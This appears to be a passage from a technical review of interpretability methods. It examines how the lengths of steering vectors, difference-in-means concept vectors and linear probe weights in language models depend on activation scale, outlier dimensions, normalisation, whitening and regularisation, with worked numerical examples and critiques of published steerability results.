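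Growth of this kind can mislead us about where in a model a concept is strongest. *Time in the Residual Stream* (Gupta and Shenk, 2026) studied how seven models represent time horizons, using prompts that ranged from one day to 500 years. Activation norms grew by one to two orders of magnitude over the depth of the models, and so did the distances between the average activations for different horizons. Relative to each layer's own scale, the response to a longer horizon peaked in the early to middle layers and then declined, although by raw length the models would seem to represent time horizon most strongly near the output.

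The placement of normalisation also matters. Llama and Qwen models normalise only each block's input. Gemma 2 also normalises the output before adding it to the stream, so the learned multipliers in this second normalisation set how much each block adds. This may be why Gemma 2's norms grow less with depth. However, they vary more between texts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured norms at the last token of prompts from ten text datasets, three quarters of the way through each model. The standard deviation was 53 per cent of the mean in Gemma-2-9B and 6 to 9 per cent in six Llama and Qwen models. They suspect the extra normalisation is responsible, although they compared existing models rather than changing the normalisation in one.

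Newer designs can change the scale again. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes several that keep magnitudes bounded by replacing plain addition with learned mixing. Its own design instead raises the variance of the residual stream to 4 to 100 times that of the ordinary version, which corresponds to activations 2 to 10 times as long.

When activation norms grow with depth, a steering vector of fixed length becomes a weaker intervention in later layers. Suppose the vector has length 10 and is at right angles to the activation. Adding it turns an activation of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but an activation of length 100 by only about 6 degrees. The next block normalises the result, so the vector affects that block almost entirely through this change of angle.

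### The apparent rise of steerability with model size

Wu and colleagues show how a missing unit of length can contribute to a false conclusion about models. They audited claims about concept representations in 17 open-weight models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They mainly asked whether larger models are easier to steer.

Wu and colleagues began with a deliberately simple procedure. For a concept such as Paris, they took the raw difference vector, multiplied it by a fixed coefficient and added it at a fixed layer. They then measured the probability that the next token would be related to the concept. In the Qwen3 models, the effect grew steadily as model size increased from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, which looked like an ability that emerges with scale. They say that no earlier steering paper had claimed this, and one had found the reverse.

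The same coefficient was not the same intervention in each model. The length of the steering vector divided by the length of the activation moved between 0.12 and 0.27, with no clear relation to size. Some models therefore received more than twice the relative push of others. (The paper's methods section says activation norms grow with model size, but its measurements within Qwen3 show them going up and down.)

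For the corrected test, Wu and colleagues scaled every steering vector to length 1, then multiplied it by a chosen fraction of the activation norm. They used 24 concepts in 12 matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo. The score was how much steering on six neutral prompts raised the log-probability of the target concept's words relative to its partner's. They chose the layer and strength that worked best on three quarters of the concepts and scored the remaining quarter, rotating until every concept had been scored. A concept passed if its own vector raised the score, its partner's vector lowered it and random vectors did neither.

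| Qwen3 model | Mean effect, settings chosen on other concepts | Concepts passing, same settings | Concepts passing, one fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.4 | 71% | 50% |
| 1.7B | 17.2 | 100% | 88% |
| 4B | 6.9 | 79% | 25% |
| 8B | 13.2 | 79% | 50% |
| 14B | 13.1 | 75% | 25% |

The last column comes from an earlier run with eight concepts, which steered every model at a layer two thirds of the way through, using a push as long as the activation. That layer was too early for all the models, since steering worked best about four fifths of the way through each one. The best strength differed between models, and too strong a push reduced the effect. Without accounting for layer and strength, the results would suggest that steerability collapses in larger models, even though the push was normalised.

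With settings chosen on other concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling of model size, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.11 to +0.73. The slope is small compared with the average effect of about 12, and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Wu and colleagues report no detectable trend but say that a moderate rise remains possible.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it comes from resampling the concepts and leaves out the differences between five separately trained models. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but an interval of about −3.7 to +4.3. The data are therefore compatible with a steep rise or a steep fall. Steering did work at every size tested, including in the five models with 24 billion parameters or more, where the effects ranged from 4.5 in Llama-3.1-70B to 22.9 in Gemma-2-27B, though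 the search over settings was coarser for these models.

The paper's own follow-up does not support the conclusion that raw units produced the false trend, because units alone were not enough to produce a clear trend once the measure of success had changed. Wu and colleagues kept the 24 concepts and the comparison with a partner concept, but varied whether the pushes were raw or normalised and whether the settings were fixed or held-out. None of the four combinations showed a significant trend. With raw pushes and fixed settings, the slope was +0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to +0.62.

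The paper makes the stronger claim that correcting any one of three choices (the units, the settings or the measure of success) removes the trend. The four combinations test only part of this claim. All four use the better measure, so they don't show what happens when only the units are corrected and the original measure is kept. In addition, the interval for raw pushes with fixed settings only just includes zero.

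The combination with normalised pushes and held-out settings again had a slope of +0.31, but its interval now ran from −2.87 to +4.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the extra width to using three prompts per concept instead of six. Halving the prompts would normally widen an interval by at most a factor of about 1.4, but this one is eight times as wide as the earlier one. The wider interval is close to the one from the simple regression, which is another reason to distrust the earlier, narrow one.

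### Dividing by the activation norm

A natural fix is to divide a vector's length by the typical activation norm at the same layer. Both lengths contain the factor c, so it cancels, even if each layer has its own factor. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reports steering strengths this way because raw vector lengths and raw coefficients are not comparable across layers and models.

The ratio also shows when a push is unnaturally large. In the vision-language model that *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) studied, the difference vectors for emotions had norms of 33 to 59, while activations at the same three layers had mean norms of about 244 to 391. A push as long as the activation, which is the strength Wu and colleagues used in their fixed setting, would have been about seven times as long as those difference vectors.

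*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* sets each push to a fraction of the current token's norm, on the grounds that the fraction has the same meaning at every layer and in every model. This is true geometrically, because the same fraction at the same angle always turns an activation by the same amount, but the effect on the model's behavior may still differ.

A researcher also has to decide which tokens count as typical. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how much norms vary within three sets of tokens, again three quarters of the way through each model. The table gives the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, averaged over the ten text collections.

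| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8% | 140% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 9% | 126% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7% | 479% | 11% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 53% | 100% | 21% |

The very large values for prompt tokens come mainly from the first few positions. In many models the first token is an attention sink, meaning it attracts a lot of attention regardless of its content, and its activation can be very large. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the usual size in Llama-3.1-8B, at layer 2, and at 11 times in Gemma-3-12B, at layer 7. One token at 310 times the usual norm makes the average norm about four times as large in a 100-token prompt and more than 16 times as large in a 20-token prompt. The same concept vector would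 then seem much shorter relative to the average activation just because the prompts were shorter. Leaving out the first token or using the median avoids most of this.

Dividing by each token's own norm avoids the average, but a sink token then receives a vector hundreds of times longer than its neighbours do. It also makes the strength of the intervention depend on everything else in the activation. If a later block adds a long component unrelated to politeness, the relative length of the politeness vector falls, even if the difference between polite and blunt texts is unchanged.

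Directions also differ in how much they affect the output. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, pushed Qwen3.5-2B from English towards Chinese at layer 18. When the push was along the language direction, 99.4 per cent of the generated characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a push of the same length in a random direction. One reason for such differences is that blocks multiply the normalised coordinates by learned weights, so much of a vector's length can come from coordinates that later blocks hardly use. Redefining length, for example by rescaling directions according to their variance, addresses a different part of this problem.

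The same relative push can also have different effects at different depths. Raj steered towards one behaviour and measured the change in others, always with pushes one fifth as long as the typical activation. The probability of the measured answer changed by an average of about 0.036 at 42 per cent of the model's depth, and by between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. However, relative length tracked general damage fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.82 with the loss of accuracy in predicting ordinary text across Raj's chosen interventions.

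A sensitivity measure can also depend on activation length even when the researcher has scaled the push correctly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures a layer's sensitivity with random pushes whose size is relative, at 1 per cent of the activation norm, but then divides the change in the model's output scores by the push's absolute length. If all the activations were ten times as long, the outputs would change by the same amount, but the reported sensitivity would be a tenth as large. A layer with longer activations can therefore seem more stable than it is. Dividing by the relative size, 0.01, would fix this.

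*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found that the raw lengths of its difference vectors varied more than a hundredfold between layers, and used the standard deviation of the model's activations along the vector's own direction as the unit instead. This also cancels c, and it adjusts for directions in which activations vary unusually widely. But the standard deviation depends on the texts used to calculate it. The paper recalculates it for each task because activations vary differently when the model answers a questionnaire than when it makes a decision.

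## Anisotropy and outlier dimensions

Dividing by a layer's typical activation norm rescales all directions equally, so large differences between them can remain. Activations are anisotropic when they vary much more, or lie much further from zero, in some directions than in others. A difference-in-means vector can then get most of its length from a direction that has little to do with the concept.

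### What cancels in a difference of means

The simplest kind of anisotropy is an offset, a vector that every activation at a layer contains. Subtracting one average from the other removes it, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out. In the toy network, adding (100, 0) to all four activations moves the polite average to (105, 4) and the blunt average to (102, 0), and their difference is still (3, 4). But the offset raises the cosine similarity between the two averages from 0.78 to more than 0.999, which makes polite and blunt requests look almost identical by that measure.

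Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's does not cancel the effect of unequal variance across directions. The sampling error in an average is largest in the directions where activations vary most, and any incidental difference between the two sets of texts is likely to be larger there too.

An outlier dimension is a single coordinate whose values are far larger than those of the other coordinates. Subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels the outlier only if its average is the same in both groups. Suppose a concept shifts 100 coordinates by 0.1 each, which gives a vector of length 1. One outlier coordinate has an average of 180 in the first group and is 2 per cent higher in the second, a difference of 3.6. The whole vector then has length √(1 + 3.6²), or about 3.7, and the outlier accounts for 93 per cent of the squared length. Doubling the concept's shift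 would only raise the length to 4.1. If the concept's shift stayed the same but the outlier differed by 3 per cent, the length would be 5.5.

Some extreme values, called massive activations, occur in only a few tokens. They cancel only if they contribute equally to both averages, and their contributions can differ even when every text begins with the same token. Suppose the first token has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, and a researcher averages over all the tokens in each text. If the blunt requests are 20 tokens long and the polite ones are 25, the first token adds 50 to the blunt average but only 40 to the polite one, so the politeness vector has a spurious −10 in that coordinate. Recording only the last token avoids this problem, unless that token is itself an outlier in one of the groups.

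### One coordinate out of 768

The average of 180 comes from *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021), which studied BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, four language models from 2018 and 2019 whose activations have 768 coordinates. In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

A cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), so we can calculate how much each coordinate contributes. Timkey and van Schijndel did this for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed over 99 per cent of the average cosine. The largest share in BERT was 88 per cent. In Word2Vec and GloVe, two older sets of word vectors, no coordinate contributed more than about 10 per cent.

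A large but constant coordinate would raise all the cosines without changing how pairs ranked by similarity. To check for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the dominant coordinate and recalculated the cosines. In XLNet's final layer, the new values explained only 3 per cent of the variance in the old ones, so the coordinate determined which tokens looked similar. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, which is the norm of a difference vector.

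These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two tokens in first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 and 0.56 for tokens elsewhere. Two groups of texts with different punctuation could therefore differ in an outlier coordinate, whatever concept is being studied. Setting the dominant coordinates to zero in the final layers of XLNet and GPT-2 hardly changed the models' predictions, so a coordinate can account for most of a vector's length while barely affecting the output.

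### Word frequency, attention and massive activations

Word frequency is another possible confound. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) found in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* that the size of the outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa correlates with how often a token appears in the training data. For one of BERT's two outliers, the correlation was strongest in the middle layers, where researchers often extract concept vectors. Formal texts probably contain rarer words than casual ones, so part of a formality vector's length could come from word frequency.

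Rare words also feature in an influential explanation of anisotropy in general, in which the usual training objective keeps pushing the vectors of rare and unused tokens in the same direction and the representations drift together. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this on models that read characters or bytes, which should be much less exposed to the problem. These models were anisotropic too, and the ones that used only characters or bytes seemed to be even more so. Speech models were also anisotropic, with an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer.

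Godey and colleagues argue that self-attention causes anisotropy. They added offsets of different sizes to the inputs of an untrained transformer block and found that the outputs were always slightly more alike than the inputs. Larger offsets also made attention sharper, concentrating it on fewer tokens. In saved copies of a BERT model from different stages of training, the average queries and keys (the vectors that attention compares) drifted along a shared line as attention became sharper.

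This is good evidence that rare tokens don't fully explain anisotropy, but "inherent" seems too strong. Of the four vision transformers that Godey and colleagues examined, one was isotropic and another had a low average cosine similarity in every layer. Attention may encourage anisotropy without making it inevitable, and word frequency may add to it. The cause matters for concept vectors because a drift common to all tokens cancels in a difference of means, whereas a component that depends on word frequency cancels only if the groups use equally common words.

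Massive activations remain widespread in large language models. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that they arise at one layer and then persist through the residual stream, in models of different sizes and families. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen et al., 2026) traces them to one coordinate in the input to a particular feed-forward block. When that coordinate is large enough (or small enough, in some models), the block's output approaches a mixture of a few columns of its last weight matrix, and those columns already have the shape of a massive activation. Because the output grows roughly with the square of the input in this range, a modest difference between two tokens before the block can become very large after it.

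Massive activations seem to carry little information about the particular input. In *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers*, Kim, Yeom and colleagues (2025) took the tokens with the most extreme values inside a feed-forward block of one vision model and compared them across different images. These tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with 0.26 for ordinary tokens. If every text or image has exactly one such token, most of its contribution will cancel when one group's average is subtracted from the other's, as long as both averages give it the same weight. If one group has more of these tokens, the difference vector will include whatever they have in common.

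### Corrections and their costs

Four common corrections use the mean or variance of activations over a reference collection of texts. Let μ be the mean activation in that collection and σᵢ the standard deviation of coordinate i.

Centring replaces each activation x with x − μ. Removing this shared offset can make cosine similarities more informative, but it cannot change the length of a difference-in-means vector, because the same μ is subtracted from both groups. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosines between words with human ratings of word similarity. Centring improved the match in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier coordinates still varied too much. A drawback of centring is that the new zero point depends on the reference texts.

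Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so xᵢ becomes (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ. In a difference vector v, coordinate vᵢ becomes vᵢ/σᵢ. In the worked example, we assume the ordinary coordinates have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correction | Length of the vector | Outlier's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| None, or centring | 3.7 | 93% |
| Standardising, if the outlier's standard deviation is 36 | 1.0 | 1% |
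| Standardising, if the outlier's standard deviation is 1 | 3.7 | 93% |
| Dropping the outlier | 1.0 | 0% |

If the outlier's standard deviation is 36, its difference of 3.6 is only a tenth of its normal variation, and after standardising it counts no more than any of the other 100 coordinates. If the standard deviation is 1, the same difference stays very large after standardising. That is reasonable, since the two groups really do differ in that coordinate, but it means standardising does not remove a confound just because it is in an outlier dimension.

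In Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human ratings, standardising gave the most consistent improvement, and the only exception was the early layers of BERT. After standardising, the later layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle ones, or better. A few coordinates had caused most of the apparent loss of word meaning near the output.

Standardising treats coordinates separately and ignores correlations between them. In many transformers, the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the outputs, but this would spread an outlier over many coordinates and change the standardised length.

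The simplest way to drop an outlier is to leave its coordinate out of the calculation. A related method, called all-but-the-top, centres the activations and then removes the directions in which they vary most. If u₁ to uₖ are those directions as unit vectors, x becomes

x − μ − Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x − μ)) uⱼ

The result depends on how many directions the researcher removes. Timkey and van Schijndel removed seven, which generally improved the match with human ratings, but the match remained poor in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Removing only one worked better for RoBERTa, and no number gave a significant improvement for GPT-2's final layer. The researcher can also remove the concept itself by mistake. If the reference texts are half polite and half blunt, politeness may be one of the directions in which they vary most, and so be among those removed.

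Outliers can also be important to the network. Puccetti and colleagues disabled BERT's two outlier dimensions in every layer by setting 48 parameters, out of 110 million, to zero. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 84.5 to 58.4 per cent. Disabling two random dimensions instead had no effect. Without the outliers, BERT predicted common words more often and rare words less often, and it lost an attention pattern that concentrates on punctuation and special tokens.

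Timkey and van Schijndel ran a different experiment, so their result does not necessarily conflict with this one. They removed one coordinate at one layer near the end of the network. The effect was negligible in XLNet and GPT-2, while in BERT the mismatch between a coordinate's size and its influence was smaller. Whether an outlier matters therefore depends on the model and on the layers involved.

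One way an outlier can matter is through normalisation, where it helps set how strongly the next block receives the other coordinates. An activation with one coordinate of 180 and 767 others of typical size 0.77 has a norm of about 181, or about 21 without the outlier. If the next block divides its input by the root mean square, deleting the outlier makes every other coordinate about 8.5 times larger after normalisation.

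Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, argue that massive activations also make the output less sensitive to small changes in the input, by pushing representations away from points where the network's response changes abruptly. During language model pretraining, the growth of massive activations closely tracked accuracy under perturbed token embeddings. This is a correlation, but it is another reason not to treat these values as noise. A length calculation that leaves out their coordinates ignores something the network may use.

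Whitening goes further than standardising because it takes correlations into account. It finds directions in which the activations vary independently and divides by the standard deviation along each one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, then

x becomes Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), and the length of v becomes √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

If Σ describes the variation within the groups, the whitened length is a kind of signal-to-noise ratio. When computed exactly, it stays the same under any rotation or stretching of the activation space, as long as we recalculate Σ.

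The main drawback of whitening is that it enlarges shifts along directions in which activations hardly vary. Suppose a concept shifts activations by 1 along a direction with standard deviation 1, and a small difference in punctuation shifts them by 0.02 along a direction with standard deviation 0.01. The punctuation shift barely affects the raw length, but after whitening it has length 2, twice that of the concept's shift.

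Whitening also makes sampling noise worse, for the same reason. Suppose almost all the variance in a 4,096-dimensional activation lies in 100 directions. Nearly all the noise in the raw difference comes from those 100 directions, but after whitening, all 4,096 contribute equally. This happens even if Σ is known exactly. Every whitened direction has variance 1, as in the earlier example, where noise alone gave a vector of length 4.0 with 500 texts per group.

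In practice, Σ also has to be estimated from data. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 texts has zero variance in at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions, so whitening would require dividing by zero. The usual solution is shrinkage, which mixes Σ with a multiple of the identity matrix so that every direction has some variance. This limits how much whitening can enlarge a direction, but the length then depends on the amount of shrinkage and can change under stretching.

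### The output does not fix an inner product

Standardising and whitening both amount to choosing a new inner product, the rule that multiplies two vectors to give a single number. The ordinary inner product multiplies matching entries and adds the results. A vector's norm is the square root of its inner product with itself. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proved in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that a language model's output probabilities do not determine which inner product is appropriate for it.

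Their argument concerns the last step of the model. The final activation λ is a vector, and every token y in the vocabulary has a vector γ(y) of the same size. The score for y is λ · γ(y), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(λ · γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ · γ(y′))

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary. Now take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β. Replace each γ(y) with Aγ(y) + β, and replace λ with A⁻ᵀλ (the inverse of A, transposed, times λ). The matrices cancel in the product, so each score is the same as before plus an amount that does not depend on y. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

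For example, multiplying the first entry of every token vector by 10 and dividing the first entry of every final activation by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. A politeness vector of (3, 4) at this point in the model becomes (0.3, 4), and its norm falls from 5 to 4.0. A formality vector of (6, 1) becomes (0.6, 1), and its norm falls from 6.1 to 1.2, so it goes from being the longer of the two vectors to the shorter. Multiplying all activations by one common factor could never reverse the order. This change is easy to make in a real transformer with a separate output matrix, by adjusting that matrix and the learned multipliers of the last normalisation.

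Park and colleagues choose among the possible inner products by requiring a causal inner product, in which the vectors of causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Language and gender are an example, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of English or French and male or female.

Park and colleagues estimate the inner product by assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of separable concepts are independent. This gives γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors, which is equivalent to whitening the vocabulary and then using the ordinary inner product. They tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 and found that most pairs were nearly at right angles under this inner product. Adding the male-to-female vector after "Long live the" raised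 the probability of "queen" relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king".

Right angles do not determine length, however. The theorem behind the estimate leaves one positive number free for each concept in a full set, and these numbers set the vectors' lengths along each concept's direction. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing them and set them all to 1. They also define the standard vector for every concept to have length 1, so in this theory length cannot show that one concept is stronger than another.

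With this choice, the length of a difference v between final activations is √(vᵀCov(γ)v), the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the changes in score that v produces. A long v therefore substantially changes the scores of some tokens relative to others. Unlike the ordinary norm, this length is the same for every choice of A and β. But it gives every token equal weight, including tokens that would almost never appear in the text.

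### Concept vectors with a natural length

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) later added a theory of length for attributes such as "is an animal". Suppose moving the final activation along some direction raises the probability of animal words without changing their probabilities relative to one another. They prove that, with a suitable origin, every animal word must have the same projection b onto that direction and every other word must have projection 0. The vector for "animal" then has that direction and length b. Adding it to the final activation raises the score of every animal word by b² relative to the other words.

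This length does not measure how strongly the model holds the concept either. The theory implies that the vector for "animal" is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". By Pythagoras' theorem,

‖mammal‖² = ‖animal‖² + ‖mammal − animal‖²

so a more specific concept never has a shorter vector than the general one that contains it. "Mammal" is longer than "animal" because it is narrower.

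Whitening makes explicit how the length of an attribute's vector depends on the number of words that share the attribute. It gives the vocabulary's projections a variance of 1 in every direction. If a share p of the vocabulary has projection b and the rest have 0, the variance is p(1 − p)b², so b = 1/√(p(1 − p)). An attribute shared by 10 per cent of the vocabulary would have a vector of length 3.3, and one shared by 1 per cent would have a vector of length 10. In a real model, words scatter around these two values, which takes up some of the variance and makes b smaller.

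Park and colleagues tested the theory on 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. In Gemma-2B, they estimated each noun category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. The remaining words had projections close to the predicted value, while random words had projections close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the token vectors.

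The evidence for right angles is more controversial. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that vectors in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly at right angles anyway and that whitening can produce the effect. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the same near-right angles appear almost everywhere. They are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned a hierarchy. This objection does not undermine the test on held-out words, which measures whether members of a category share a projection.

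Even if the theory is right, it applies only to concepts that correspond to a set of tokens. "Mammal" has an obvious set, but deception and flattery don't, because a model can do either in ordinary words.

Most concept vectors also come from the middle layers, which are explicitly outside the scope of both papers. The softmax argument does not apply to the residual stream there, because later blocks normalise it by dividing by its root mean square. If we stretched one coordinate tenfold, the root mean square would grow a lot for some activations and hardly at all for others, so the division would not cancel the change. In general, only rotations and a common change of scale are compatible with this normalisation. The ratio between two vectors' lengths at the same middle layer is therefore much less arbitrary than at the final activation, though this does not show that the ratio measures strength.

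Queries and keys are different, even in the middle layers, because attention uses only their products. Applying an invertible matrix to all the queries and its inverse transpose to all the keys can change their lengths and angles, but leaves those products the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* concludes that the lengths and angles of queries and keys are not properties of the function the model computes. The common method of encoding token positions by rotating queries and keys narrows the choice of matrices but does not eliminate it.

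Training may favour some geometries even where the outputs do not. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues that gradient descent can favour ordinary Euclidean geometry, so that independent concepts end up almost at right angles. That would help explain why ordinary cosine similarities are often informative, but the result is about angles rather than lengths. Researchers can still justify whitening middle-layer activations as a way to adjust for unequal variance, but the causal inner product does not justify it.

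## Why a probe's weights have a different kind of length

A probe's weight vector has as many entries as an activation, but in different units. The weights convert an activation into a score, so each one is measured in score per unit of activation. If every activation in a network doubles, a difference-in-means vector also doubles in length, but a probe's weight vector only needs to be half as long to give the same scores.

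If the toy network's activations double, halving the probe's weights from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.4) and keeping its constant at −3.7 leaves every score unchanged. The weight vector's length falls from 1 to 0.5, while the difference-in-means vector's length grows from 5 to 10. A researcher who compared the original and doubled networks by vector length would reach opposite conclusions depending on which vector they used.

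The same thing happens when only one coordinate changes scale. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, simulated activations with two coordinates and multiplied the one that carried the concept by 1,000. Logistic regression's weight for this coordinate shrank in proportion, so the weight vector turned away from the concept.

Standardising the activations before training avoids this, but the probe then has two weight vectors with different lengths, one for standardised activations and one for raw activations. To get the raw weights, a researcher has to divide each standardised weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does. For an outlier coordinate with a standard deviation of 36, the raw weight is 36 times smaller than the standardised one.

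### How training sets the length

Most probes use logistic regression, which converts scores into probabilities. Let m be an example's score, with its sign chosen so that m is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. The loss for that example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The toy probe's average loss is 0.080. Doubling its weights and constant lowers the loss to 0.007, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to less than a billionth. Scaling the probe up this way never moves a request to the other side of zero, but it always lowers the loss, so no length minimizes it.

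Data are linearly separable when some linear probe classifies every training example correctly. For such data, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent without a penalty lengthens the weights without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Eventually, training for a million steps instead of a thousand makes the vector about twice as long. The direction slowly settles on the one that leaves the widest gap between the groups. In their experiment, Adam, another popular optimiser, settled on a different direction.

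Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its training data. Between passes 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on new images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because the larger norm made the remaining mistakes more confident. The rest of the network was changing too, so this is only a rough analogy for a probe trained on fixed activations.

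Separable data are common in work on language models. With 4,096 coordinates and 1,000 texts, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling, including a random one. The length of an unpenalised probe's weights then depends largely on when the researcher stopped training.

Regularisation prevents the endless growth by adding a penalty for long weights to the loss. The length is then finite, but it depends on the size of the penalty. The simplest case has one example at +1, one at −1 and no constant. If the penalty is λw²/2, where w is the weight, the best weight is as follows.

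| Penalty setting λ | Best weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 5.2 |
| 0.00001 | 9.3 |

The penalty also breaks the rule about units. If the examples move to +2 and −2 and λ stays at 0.1, the best weight falls from 1.6 to 1.3 instead of halving, because a smaller weight now gives the same scores and so incurs a smaller penalty. Halving the weight exactly would require a λ four times as large. Probes trained with identical settings on two models whose activations differ only in scale can therefore give different scores.

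A support vector machine explicitly chooses the direction with the widest gap between the two classes. In its strictest form, it finds the shortest weight vector that gives every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The distance from the boundary to the nearest example, called the margin, is 1/‖w‖, so a longer weight vector means a narrower margin.

On the toy data the weights are (2/7, 2/7), with a norm of 0.40 and a margin of 2.5. Moving both blunt requests by (1.5, 1.5) brings them closer to the polite ones. The margin falls to 1.4 and the norm of the weights rises to 0.71, while the difference-in-means vector shrinks from 5 to 2.9. The same relation affects unpenalised logistic regression, where the weights grow faster if the margin is narrow. (In practice, most support vector machines tolerate some violations of the margin at a price the researcher sets, and the length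 depends on that price too.)

Linear discriminant analysis has a formula for its weights. It treats each group as a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix Σ and uses

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the group means. If these assumptions hold, no other linear score separates the groups better, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes. With a single coordinate, the weight is the gap between the means divided by the variance. The table compares it with the gap divided by the standard deviation, a measure of separation called the discriminability index, or d′.

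| Gap | Standard deviation | Weight | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 20 | 2 |

The second row repeats the first row with all activations divided by ten. This makes the gap a tenth as long and the weight vector ten times as long, but the groups overlap exactly as much as before.

Logistic regression would reach the same two weights given unlimited data of this kind, because normal distributions always overlap and the loss then has a minimum at a finite length. The weight here is the change in the log-odds of the concept per unit of activation, but it still does not measure separation. If the gap stays at 2 and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5, d′ doubles to 4 but the weight quadruples to 8.

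Dividing by the variance gives low-variance directions even more relative weight than whitening does. In the earlier example, whitening made a tiny punctuation shift twice as long as the concept shift. The probe weights in that example are 1 for the concept and 200 for punctuation, so almost all the length of the weight vector comes from punctuation.

Regularisation can reduce this effect by changing the direction of the weights as well as their length. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* uses a family of directions, set by one regularisation parameter, that runs from the discriminant weights to the difference in means. Moving towards the difference in means has the same effect as shrinkage in whitening, gradually reducing the extra weight given to low-variance directions.

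### Filters and patterns

A probe can also give a large weight to a coordinate that, on its own, contains no information about the concept. Suppose coordinate 1 is the sum of a politeness signal and a topic signal, and coordinate 2 is one tenth of the topic signal. Each topic is equally common among polite and blunt requests, so coordinate 2 alone can't predict politeness, and the difference-in-means vector is zero there. But subtracting ten times coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 removes the topic signal and leaves only the politeness signal. The probe's weights are therefore (1, −10), with a norm of about 10, and nearly all of that length comes from the weight that cancels the topic signal.

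Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings and took large weights as a sign of where in the brain a process takes place. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place. Probe weights are what they call a filter, which combines the measurements to extract a signal, rather than a pattern, which describes how strongly the signal appears in each measurement.

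In one of the paper's examples, two groups have means of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel's mean differs between them. The noise in the two channels has a correlation of about −0.77. When noise pushes the first channel up, it tends to push the second down, so adding some of the second channel cancels part of the noise. The best weights are proportional to (1, 2), which gives the second channel twice the weight of the first even though it can't distinguish the groups on its own. The large second weight improves classification, raising the correlation between score and label from 0.83 with the first channel alone to 0.92.

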